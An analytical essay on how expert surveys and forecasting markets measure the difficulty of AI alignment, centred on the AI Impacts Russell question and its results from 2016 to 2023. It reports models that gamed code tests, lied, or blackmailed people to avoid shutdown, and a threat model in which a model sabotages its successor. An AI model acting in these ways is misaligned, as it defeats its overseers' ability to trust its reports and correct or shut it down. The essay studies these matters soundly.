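# What survey and forecast questions about the difficulty of AI alignment measure

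## Background: six things "hard" can mean when people speak of AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test or please some judge. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, and that may differ from what the developer intended. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives examples from early 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests that its code had to pass, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

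Since 2016, survey researchers have asked AI experts how hard AI alignment is, mainly through an item that quotes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (the Russell question). Forecasters now bet on related questions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that there is "little scientific consensus" on the answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

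### What people want the number for

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible" and describes three scenarios, each calling for different work. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human ratings are already largely sufficient, and the company might turn to misuse and economic disruption instead. In the intermediate scenario, safety takes substantial scientific and engineering effort, and Anthropic's main job is to find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and the job is to prove this and warn others. Anthropic does not know which scenario it is in. It also warns that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so present models may not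 show how difficult the problem is.

Governments would face the same choice. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the United States has brought AGI development into a single state project, and recommends that the project keep reassessing how hard alignment is and stay ready to halt. Trouble fixing deception or reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) would be evidence that alignment is hard, while fixes that keep working as models grow would suggest it is easier. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate how donors should divide their money between the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants AI development stopped, would lift the stop only once "the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann (2026) quotes and criticises that statement in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable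 nor Sufficient*.

Beliefs about how hard alignment is also affect individual careers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks current strategies will be enough.

"Hard" can refer to several different quantities, and a single scale can measure only one. Chris Olah of Anthropic put the possible difficulty of alignment on a single scale, with the steam engine towards the easy end, the Apollo programme further up, and P versus NP, a major unsolved problem in theoretical computer science, beyond that. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's range more finely.

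### Six senses

Someone who calls alignment hard may mean any of the following.

1. Failure by default: ordinary development produces misaligned systems unless somebody does special work to prevent it.
2. Effort needed: a solution takes much labour, much time or an insight that nobody has yet had.
3. Reliability needed: developers can afford very few failures, or get no second try after a bad one.
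4. Chance of solving it in time: a solution is unlikely to arrive before very capable AI does.
5. Difficulty relative to other AI problems: alignment is harder than the other things AI researchers work on.
6. Difficulty of getting solutions adopted: working methods exist or will exist, but they cost so much that companies and governments are unlikely to use them.

MIRI's researchers take about the strongest view there is on failure by default. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%,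 even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both statements take today's methods as the baseline, and those methods already include a lot of alignment work. A respondent who imagines a developer doing none of that work has a different default in mind, and could give a much higher figure than Dalrymple without disagreeing with him.

Leike is fairly optimistic about how much effort alignment will take. He reports that simple interventions are very effective. Adding some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data reduced "agentic misalignment", the family of behaviours that includes the blackmail, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also says that his field is still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what present models produce. Aligning superintelligence remains unsolved, and his team spent a good part of 2025 on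 tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He is still optimistic because he thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest of it.

Under that plan, an answer of "much effort" is incomplete unless it specifies whose effort. frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, raises the possibility that AIs might find it easy to align their successors with their own values even if people find it hard to align AIs with human ones. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, expects alignment to take more work than Leike's examples suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls it "very possible" that alignment belongs with the Apollo programme on Olah's scale. He thinks the successes so far do little to rule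 this out, because researchers have only caught misaligned models whose misalignment people could easily verify.

Garriga-Alonso disputed Hubinger's case in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Their disagreement was largely about how many failures people can survive. Garriga-Alonso called alignment "much easier than expected because we can fail at it many times" and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He argued that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost so much, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next. In his view, each aligned model can then help align the next, slightly smarter one.

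Hubinger granted that one model is unlikely to seize power directly, but he worries about sabotage. He thinks developers will very likely use each model to design its successor, and a misaligned model could align that successor with itself and rely on it to do the rest. He added that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between a model and its overseer widens with each generation. Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that merges many benchmarks), objected that capabilities on that index rise linearly, which suggests a constant gap. Hubinger conceded that the measurement is tricky. He and Garriga-Alonso agree in thinking that current models are well aligned.

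The reliability people need can also rise over time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, describes models that have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, alignment is getting harder every year in the reliability sense, even though models are becoming more aligned.

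The chance of solving alignment in time depends on both when alignment is solved and when superintelligence arrives. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, cites both the trajectory of capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment" as reasons to fear an irreversible loss of control very soon. Two months later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Patel summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. Two survey respondents could agree that alignment needs five more years of work and still rate its difficulty differently, because one who expects superintelligence in twenty years can call it easy, while one who expects it next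 year can call it close to hopeless.

The clearest argument that alignment is harder than other AI problems comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, measure it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the powerful system. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are systematically bad at such judgements, and that iteration, which usually corrects errors in science, may come too late in alignment. The argument is persuasive about the difficulty of checking alignment work but less informative about how much work there is. Any ranking also depends on the other problems.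 If AI researchers solve those quickly, alignment moves up the ranking even though it has not become harder.

Some people who think alignment is solvable worry most about adoption. In December 2025, Transformer reports, Stuart Russell said that safe, aligned AI is possible but will not come without regulation, because companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to reach the risk levels society accepts from, say, nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written that political will and heavy investment could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". At least one company has recently given up a planned product over alignment problems. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI scrapped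 GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, after tests showed it to be deceptive. The article's title gives Russell's view, which sounds gloomier than it did ten months earlier.

Many statements fit more than one of these senses. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. They began by surveying their disagreements, each raising a hand higher the more he disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach" of today's institutions and of any that closely resemble them. In response, Irving raised his hand high. But the claim could be about how much insight the problem demands, whether institutions would act on a solution they had, or both, and we can't tell from the raised hand which of these Irving was rejecting.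 Irving is also concerned, though. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded that June, he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

### Two respondents who expect the same future

Imagine two machine learning researchers, Ines and Tomas, who agree about everything that will happen. They expect AGI in 2033. They think ordinary training, with no special precautions, has a one in ten chance of producing an AGI that works seriously against its developers, and that nobody could undo the damage if it did. They also think 5,000 researcher-years of alignment work would cut that chance to one in a thousand, that researchers will finish this work in 2032, and that every major company will use the results. They agree that a typical large problem elsewhere in AI, such as reliable planning over many months, takes ten times as much labour.

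A survey now asks them whether alignment is harder or easier than other problems in AI. Ines ticks "easier" because she is thinking about effort, and alignment takes a tenth of the usual labour. Tomas is thinking about reliability and ticks "harder". A planning system that fails once in a hundred uses is a decent product, and its makers can repair it in the next version, but alignment has to work almost without exception and on the first occasion.

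Neither expert has made a mistake. They have no conflicting predictions to bet on, and no experiment would bring their answers together, because they don't disagree about any fact an experiment could reveal. The survey report will still show them disagreeing.

People with opposite expectations can just as easily give the same answer. Mara expects alignment research to fail and an AGI to take over in 2034. She also ticks "harder", so the report will count her with Tomas, who expects things to go well.

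Real disagreements are messier, but some look partly like this. Leike and Hubinger work at the same company. Both think that recent models are fairly well aligned and that overseeing systems smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and both want AI to do much of the remaining research. Yet Leike writes in his subtitle that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", while Hubinger calls it hard in his title. They probably do differ somewhat in what they expect, since Hubinger stresses hidden misalignment more, but they differ less than their headlines suggest.

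### Aligned with what?

"Alignment" also has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that researchers pursue under that name. Task Reliability means that a system competently does what its developers or users want. Social Judiciousness means that AI systems, in the settings where people use them, do not create or worsen harmful social trends such as polarisation or discrimination. Takeover Avoidance means that very capable future systems do not aim at outcomes that are bad for people.

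These can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors reduces misinformation, and so helps with Social Judiciousness. A researcher worried about takeover may object that the same training makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at deceiving its overseers, unless it is paired with specific countermeasures. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished succeeds on Task Reliability but may still be a social failure.

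The senses of "hard" apply differently to each ideal. Developers can measure Task Reliability on ordinary tests and try again after a failure, but the worry about having no second try applies to Takeover Avoidance. Respondents with different ideals in mind may therefore rate different problems. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover, and broader uses spread in the following years. By 2022 OpenAI researchers were calling language models "not aligned with their users" because the models produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Researchers surveyed AI experts throughout that period, so a change in the answers could come partly from a change in what respondents understood "alignment" to mean.

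Many authors define alignment by human values, which are a more demanding target than developers' intentions. Großmann, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate targets, and argues that values differ between people, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself. He also argues that no general guarantee is available even with a fixed target, citing a proof that no procedure can decide, for every system of a sufficiently expressive kind, whether it meets a non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results, and narrow alignment problems may still be solvable. But anyone who takes "solved" to mean "guaranteed in general" has a reason to answer "never" that has little to do with how well AI systems will behave. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses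 a more practical standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, where one of his conditions is that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents.

### A few terms from surveys and forecasting

Many surveys offer a five-point scale, such as "much easier", "easier", "about as hard", "harder" and "much harder". This scale ranks the answers but does not define how far apart they are, so "much harder" might mean twice as hard to one person and a thousand times as hard to another.

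When respondents give numbers, analysts usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If five people put the risk of some disaster at 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% and 90%, the median is 10%, while the average is nearly 28%. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell that someone answered 90%.

A respondent's reading of a question is the sense they take it to have. Researchers can test whether wording affects answers with a split-sample test. They divide respondents at random, ask one group "How hard is alignment?" and the other, say, "How much work will alignment take?", and compare the answers. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Ines and Tomas would give the same answer to the second version.

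Forecasting platforms also need resolution criteria, the rules that determine which observable event makes a question resolve yes or no. When nobody can observe the thing of interest directly, the platform has to use a proxy question about an observable event that stands in for it. Manifold, a platform where people trade on predictions, has a small market of this kind called *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* It uses the three scenarios from Anthropic's 2023 post, and its traders have put 56% on the intermediate scenario, 11% on the optimistic, 4% on the pessimistic and 29% on Anthropic making no such statement before 2030. The market resolves according to what Anthropic says, so a trader who knew exactly how hard alignment is could still lose money on it.

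## What AI researchers have been asked since 2016, and the case for taking their answers at face value

AI researchers have been asked the Russell question in the same words since 2016. The question is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey), which Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led four times. Most of the survey is about when machines will be able to do particular jobs and how good or bad the results will be for humanity. The Russell question comes near the end.

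### Who answers, and which questions they see

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied, a response rate of 21%. Most of these people worked in universities, and their median career length was six years.

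In 2022 AI Impacts returned to the same two conferences, which were by then much larger, for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It wrote to about 4,271 authors from a randomly chosen half of the total, and 738 (17%) replied.

The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe collecting about 21,800 names and finding 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward, because people offered money in a pilot had replied at a substantially higher rate. Of the researchers with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The 2024 paper was a preprint, and in October 2025 a journal published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, under the same title, that covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

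Each respondent gets a random selection of the survey's questions, which keeps the time down to about 15 minutes. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because the selection is random, the people who get a question are a fair sample of everyone who took part. If a question has only 700 answers in 2023, that is because the other 2,000 people weren't asked it, not because they refused to answer.

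About 270 people probably answered the Russell question in 2022, though AI Impacts gives no separate count on its results page for that year. In its published questionnaire, the Russell question and another about how much society should prioritise AI safety research are both labelled "6 of 7", so each respondent probably got one or the other. In 2022, 536 people finished the survey and 263 answered the question on priorities, which leaves about 270 for the Russell question. The same subtraction gives about 1,320 for 2023.

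### One argument and three questions about it

Respondents first read an abridged passage that Stuart Russell wrote in 2014. His main concern is that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they might become conscious. A good decision here is one whose expected outcome scores highly on a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Russell sees two difficulties. The utility function may not match human values, which are at best very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

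Russell then gives a mathematical reason why omitting something from the objective can do so much damage. If a system chooses values for n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

A small example shows why. Suppose a system divides a factory's 24-hour day between production, maintenance and rest for the staff, and its objective counts only production. Here n is 3 and k is 1. The system maximises f(x₁), where f rises with hours of production, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 24 and no negative hours. An hour of maintenance or rest adds nothing to f and leaves one less hour for production, so the best solution is x₁ = 24 and x₂ = x₃ = 0. The system eliminates rest without being told to, because the objective gives rest no value. Russell compares this to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His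 claim needs the word "often" because maximising production wouldn't affect a variable that didn't compete with it.

Respondents then answer three questions about the argument. They say whether it "points at an important problem", with five options from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". They say how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared to other problems in AI, from "much less valuable" to "much more valuable". Finally, they say how hard they consider the problem "compared to other problems in AI", choosing from much easier, easier, as hard as other problems, harder and much harder. The third question, which matters most here, is on its face about difficulty relative to other AI problems, the fifth of the six senses of "hard".

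Russell writes about the values of the whole human race rather than the intentions of developers or users, and he never uses the phrase "the alignment problem". But Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that most respondents considered "the alignment problem" very important and harder than other problems. In the journal version, they replaced that label with a reference to Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI. This is better because a respondent could think Russell's argument a poor account of alignment and rate it accordingly.

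### The answers

The 2016 figures below come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 figures come from AI Impacts. For 2023, the journal article by Grace and colleagues gives the top two answers on importance and hardness as numbers and shows the rest in a chart. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: not a real problem | 11% | 4% | – |
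| Importance: not an important problem | 19% | 14% | – |
| Importance: moderately important | 31% | 24% | – |
| Importance: very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Importance: among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Value today: much less valuable | 22% | 10% | – |
| Value today: less valuable | 41% | 30% | – |
| Value today: as valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | – |
| Value today: more valuable | 7% | 19% | – |
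| Value today: much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | – |
| Hardness: much easier | 7% | 5% | – |
| Hardness: easier | 19% | 9% | – |
| Hardness: as hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | – |
| Hardness: harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Hardness: much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The 2017 paper lists the fourth option on importance as "an important problem". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives it as "very important", the wording also used in later years, so the 2017 paper seems to shorten the label.

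Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who called the problem harder or much harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%, and the median answer went from "as hard as other problems" to "harder". The share who chose one of the two highest ratings for importance rose from 39% to 58%. The share who thought the problem less valuable to work on than others fell from 63% to 40%. In 2023, respondents again did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

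Summaries of these figures depend a good deal on where the writer divides the response scale. In a 2017 blog post about the first survey, Grace described "broad support" for AI safety arguments among machine learning researchers, noting that two thirds called Russell's problem at least moderately important and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Both figures are correct, but nearly two thirds of respondents thought the problem was less valuable to work on than others.

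In 2023 the share answering "harder" or "much harder" was again 57%, although AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two venues to six and had almost four times as many respondents. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with the full sample and found very similar opinions. It is therefore unlikely that NeurIPS and ICML researchers had changed their views and that respondents from the added venues happened to offset the change.

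Some individual answers shifted within the totals between 2022 and 2023. "Much harder" fell from 26% to 21%, while "harder" rose by the same five points. "Among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%. If about 270 people answered in 2022 and 1,320 in 2023, chance could easily explain the drop in "much harder", but probably not the drop in the top importance rating. Chance cannot explain the rise in hardness ratings between 2016 and 2022, which is about five times its standard error even if only 170 people answered in 2016.

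That rise does not necessarily mean that individual researchers changed their minds. The field had grown so much that most of the people who answered in 2022 can't have answered in 2016. To compare the same people over time, AI Impacts recontacted everyone who had completed earlier surveys and asked them the same questions as before, but its 2022 results page does not report their answers separately.

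AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025 Grace still described those results as "coming soon", so the table stops at 2023.

### Grace's defence of the method

Taken at face value, the hardness figures mean that a majority of researchers at leading AI venues think avoiding Russell's problem is harder than solving a typical problem in AI. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace set out the case for trusting the survey. She thinks most criticisms come from misunderstandings of how the survey works, and concedes that AI Impacts' terse description of the 2022 round may have encouraged these misunderstandings.

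She and her colleagues first test their questions on people who take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means and how they are reaching an answer. This can reveal problems that the answers alone would hide. For example, a tester might tick "harder" while explaining that the problem will take fifty years, which shows the researchers which sense of "hard" the tester had in mind. For the 2016 survey, the team developed its questions through a series of interviews with machine learning researchers.

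According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the answers easier to compare across years. Baobao Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions in their 2019 follow-up survey, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own for that reason. The Russell question kept its wording, so a new phrase cannot explain the rise from 33% to 57%.

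Critics have also suspected that many respondents skipped questions. Grace replies that they are mistaking questions respondents were never shown, because of random allocation, for questions they declined to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90% of those who saw the most skipped question answered it. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the final page.

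Grace then considers a worst case, in which the 5% who left early were the respondents least worried about AI, and the least worried 5% of those who stayed skipped the second question about extinction. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the published answers. That is still a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the published median.

The same calculation can be done for hardness. Of every 100 people who started the 2023 survey, 95 reached the end, and about 91 would have answered a typical question they were due to see. If 57% of those 91 said "harder" or "much harder", that is 52 people, which is still a bare majority of the original 100 even if the other nine would all have disagreed.

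The 2022 result is less reliable. Only 73% of the people who started that survey finished it, and the Russell question was on the second-to-last step. If everyone who left would have disagreed, and people skipped questions as rarely as in 2023, the share who agreed falls to about 40%. There is no sign that anything so extreme happened, and many may have left out of boredom. But Grace's claim that hardly anyone drops out is about the 2023 survey, and the apparent stability since 2022 depends on the 2022 figure too.

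Grace also defends the 15% response rate. A 2003 analysis by Hamilton found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but larger mailings had lower rates, with around 10% expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace also cites, was 53% larger, recruited people in similar ways, and got a 4% response rate.

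She says there is little reason to think the respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, but she wants to hear their guesses anyway because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the answers refute that. The hardness item supports a similar argument. Only 14% of respondents in 2022 called Russell's problem easier or much easier than other problems, which is evidence against the belief that AI researchers regard it as a trivial bit of engineering. This holds whether the true figure at the other end of the scale is 57% or 45%.

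### Do worried researchers answer more often?

A more serious objection is that people who worry about AI may be more willing to take a survey about its future. The invitations link to earlier surveys and name Grace and her colleagues, whose affiliations connect them with the AI safety community. If mostly worried researchers reply, the 57% mainly reflects their views.

Grace grants that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says a handful have written to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. She also knows of a few people who refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of those who don't reply, though she doubts the true figure is that high.

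She has several reasons for thinking the overall effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. Fewer people could have recognised the survey in 2016, when it was new, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both then and in 2023.

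Her best evidence comes from respondents who have thought little about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for it. AI Impacts asks how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal" in 2023, so committed AI safety people made up roughly a tenth of the sample at most. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

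This is a good argument about the extinction median, but it doesn't directly apply to hardness, because a median can stay the same while the share of people on one side of a line changes. The first half of the check can still be repeated for hardness. Even if all of the 10.3% who have thought a great deal about the subject answered "harder" or "much harder", about 52% of the remaining respondents also gave one of those answers. The second half would require checking how people who had thought little about the subject rated hardness. This would not be difficult, because AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers.

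Opinion varies with how much people have thought about the question. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give a median extinction probability of 9% for respondents who had thought about it a lot or a great deal and 5% for those who had thought about it little. They also report that 71% of the first group put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the second. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which gives the first group a median of 5%, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. Respondents who had thought more do seem to give higher probabilities, but it is unclear how much higher.

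Another result from the survey counts against the idea that the sample is full of alarmed activists, although Grace doesn't use it for this purpose. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". In 2022 the two answers together made up 59%. AI safety campaigners would not give these answers. Many respondents seem to think other people's fears are confused and still take risks from AI seriously.

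For the 2023 round, the researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't, to compare the two groups. Relative to the base rate, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much. Because respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction probabilities, Grace points out that a perfectly balanced sample would probably look somewhat more worried.

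This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic traits had little connection with respondents' beliefs about AI's arrival or its outcome. If so, a sample could match the population on all those traits and still differ from it in opinion.

Because 85% of the people contacted did not reply, even a modest difference between their views and those of the respondents could erase a bare majority. Of those who replied, 57% called Russell's problem harder or much harder. If 48% of the others would have said the same, the share across everyone contacted would be just over 49%. Grace argues only against a massive bias, and her reasons are good, but they are not strong enough to exclude a gap of nine points. "About half, perhaps somewhat more" is therefore a safer description of AI researchers in general than "a majority".

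### Which parts of the defence concern meaning

The response rate, the payments, the vague invitation, the low rate of skipping and the comparison with people who didn't reply help show whose opinions the survey collected, but not what those opinions were about. Even if every author at all six venues had replied, Ines and Tomas from the first section would still have ticked different boxes while expecting the same future.

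The think-aloud testing is the strongest part of Grace's case about what the questions mean to respondents, but she describes the procedure without reporting what testers said about the word "hard". Testing also doesn't guarantee that misread questions get fixed. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say that their experience with question testing makes them suspect some misreadings of the questions on automating jobs, including one that contradicts the wording, yet those questions stayed in use. A designer who wants to compare answers across years has a strong reason to keep wording that some people misread, since correcting it would break the comparison.

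Respondents also evidently distinguished between the three Russell questions, rather than using them all to express a general mood about AI risk. In 2022, 57% called the problem harder than others, but only 27% called it more valuable to work on today, and 40% called it less valuable. This makes it more credible that the hardness answers are about hardness, though it doesn't show which kind.

Some respondents may have had to say how hard it would be to solve a problem they did not believe existed. In 2016, 11% said that Russell's argument did not point at a real problem. The published questionnaire has no instruction telling them to stop there, although AI Impacts warns that its printed copy leaves out information about how respondents moved through the survey. By 2022, only 4% said the problem was not real, which could explain part of the fall in "easier" and "much easier" answers.

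Constant wording matters for both sampling and meaning. Respondents to the Russell question read the same passage in every round, and it spells out the argument they have to judge, so the topic should not have changed as the word "alignment" took on new uses. Grace could emphasize this advantage more.

Respondents compare Russell's problem with "other problems in AI", and those problems changed a lot between surveys. In 2016, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could write a good high-school history essay in a little under ten years. By the 2023 survey, ChatGPT could write one. Progress on other problems would have made Russell's seem harder by comparison, which could explain part of the rise between 2016 and 2022 in the share of respondents who called it harder than others. That explanation fits the next year less well. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys,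 and respondents forecast earlier dates for most of the tasks they considered, but the share calling Russell's problem harder than others did not rise.

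## The case that a single answer about hardness mixes several judgements

The 57% of respondents who called Russell's problem harder or much harder in 2023 may not all have been judging the same thing, because the wording left room for them to differ on what the problem was, what "hard" meant, and which alternatives to compare it with. Treating the figure as a measurement of difficulty assumes that they roughly agreed on all three.

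Respondents also had little time to work it out, with about 15 minutes for the whole survey. AI Impacts asked only for their "current best guesses" in the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire. Many respondents probably knew little about the problem beyond Russell's passage. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, which Russell covers in one sentence. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

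### "This problem"

Russell writes "Now we have a problem" and then describes two problems: the difficulty of specifying human values, and the tendency of capable systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The survey's questions refer only to "this argument" and "this problem", so respondents have to decide whether "this problem" means specifying values, preventing AI systems from seeking power, or the whole risk that Russell describes.

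These could get very different ratings. A respondent thinking about specifying values has just read that they are "(at best) very difficult to pin down", which is close to an answer to the hardness question. (This may have pushed up the answers in every round, but it can't explain the rise since 2016, because the passage hasn't changed.) A respondent thinking about power-seeking might imagine engineers restricting a system's access to money and computers, and consider that routine. Another might think a system that resists being switched off is the worst problem in the field.

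A rating of the whole argument is still ambiguous. If a solution has to both get the values right and prevent power-seeking, the problem is at least as hard as the harder of those tasks. But perhaps either would be enough, in which case the problem is only as hard as the easier one. A system with exactly the right values could acquire resources without hurting anyone, and developers could correct a system with the wrong values as long as it didn't resist.

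AI researchers seem to hold different opinions about the two parts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point about King Midas. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Respondents were rating likelihood rather than difficulty, but their answers suggest that many researchers accept one half of Russell's argument and doubt the other. The answers about hardness don't show which half people were rating.

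In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 66 respondents said that Russell's argument did not point at a real problem, but the hardness question got only 48 fewer answers than the importance question. So at least a dozen people must have rated the difficulty of a problem they thought did not exist. They are too few to affect the totals, but their answers are hard to interpret.

### "Hard"

Other questions in the same survey are much more specific than the hardness question, which gives no date, level of capability or standard of success. One asks whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and defines "true reasons" as a correct account of the system's internal decision-making that people can understand. Of the 912 respondents, 20% gave this better than even odds. Readers know what those respondents were predicting and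 will be able to check it, at least roughly, in 2028.

The hardness question sets no deadline, so a respondent might expect Russell's problem to take forty years and still call it "as hard as other problems", since plenty of problems in AI have taken that long. Whether forty years is too slow depends on when highly advanced AI arrives, but the question doesn't require respondents to compare the two dates. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, though individual forecasts varied enormously.

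The passage mentions "highly advanced AI" and "sufficiently capable" systems without saying how capable they are. This matters because, as Leike says, alignment researchers still work with models whose output people can read and understand. A respondent who pictures a somewhat better ChatGPT is rating the difficulty of a different task from one who pictures superintelligence.

The standard of success is just as unclear. Russell worries that a system's objective may not be "perfectly aligned" with what people value. A solution that has to be perfect and satisfy eight billion people who disagree with each other may well be impossible, while one that only has to prevent disasters could be fairly easy. A respondent who believes both could reasonably choose either end of the scale.

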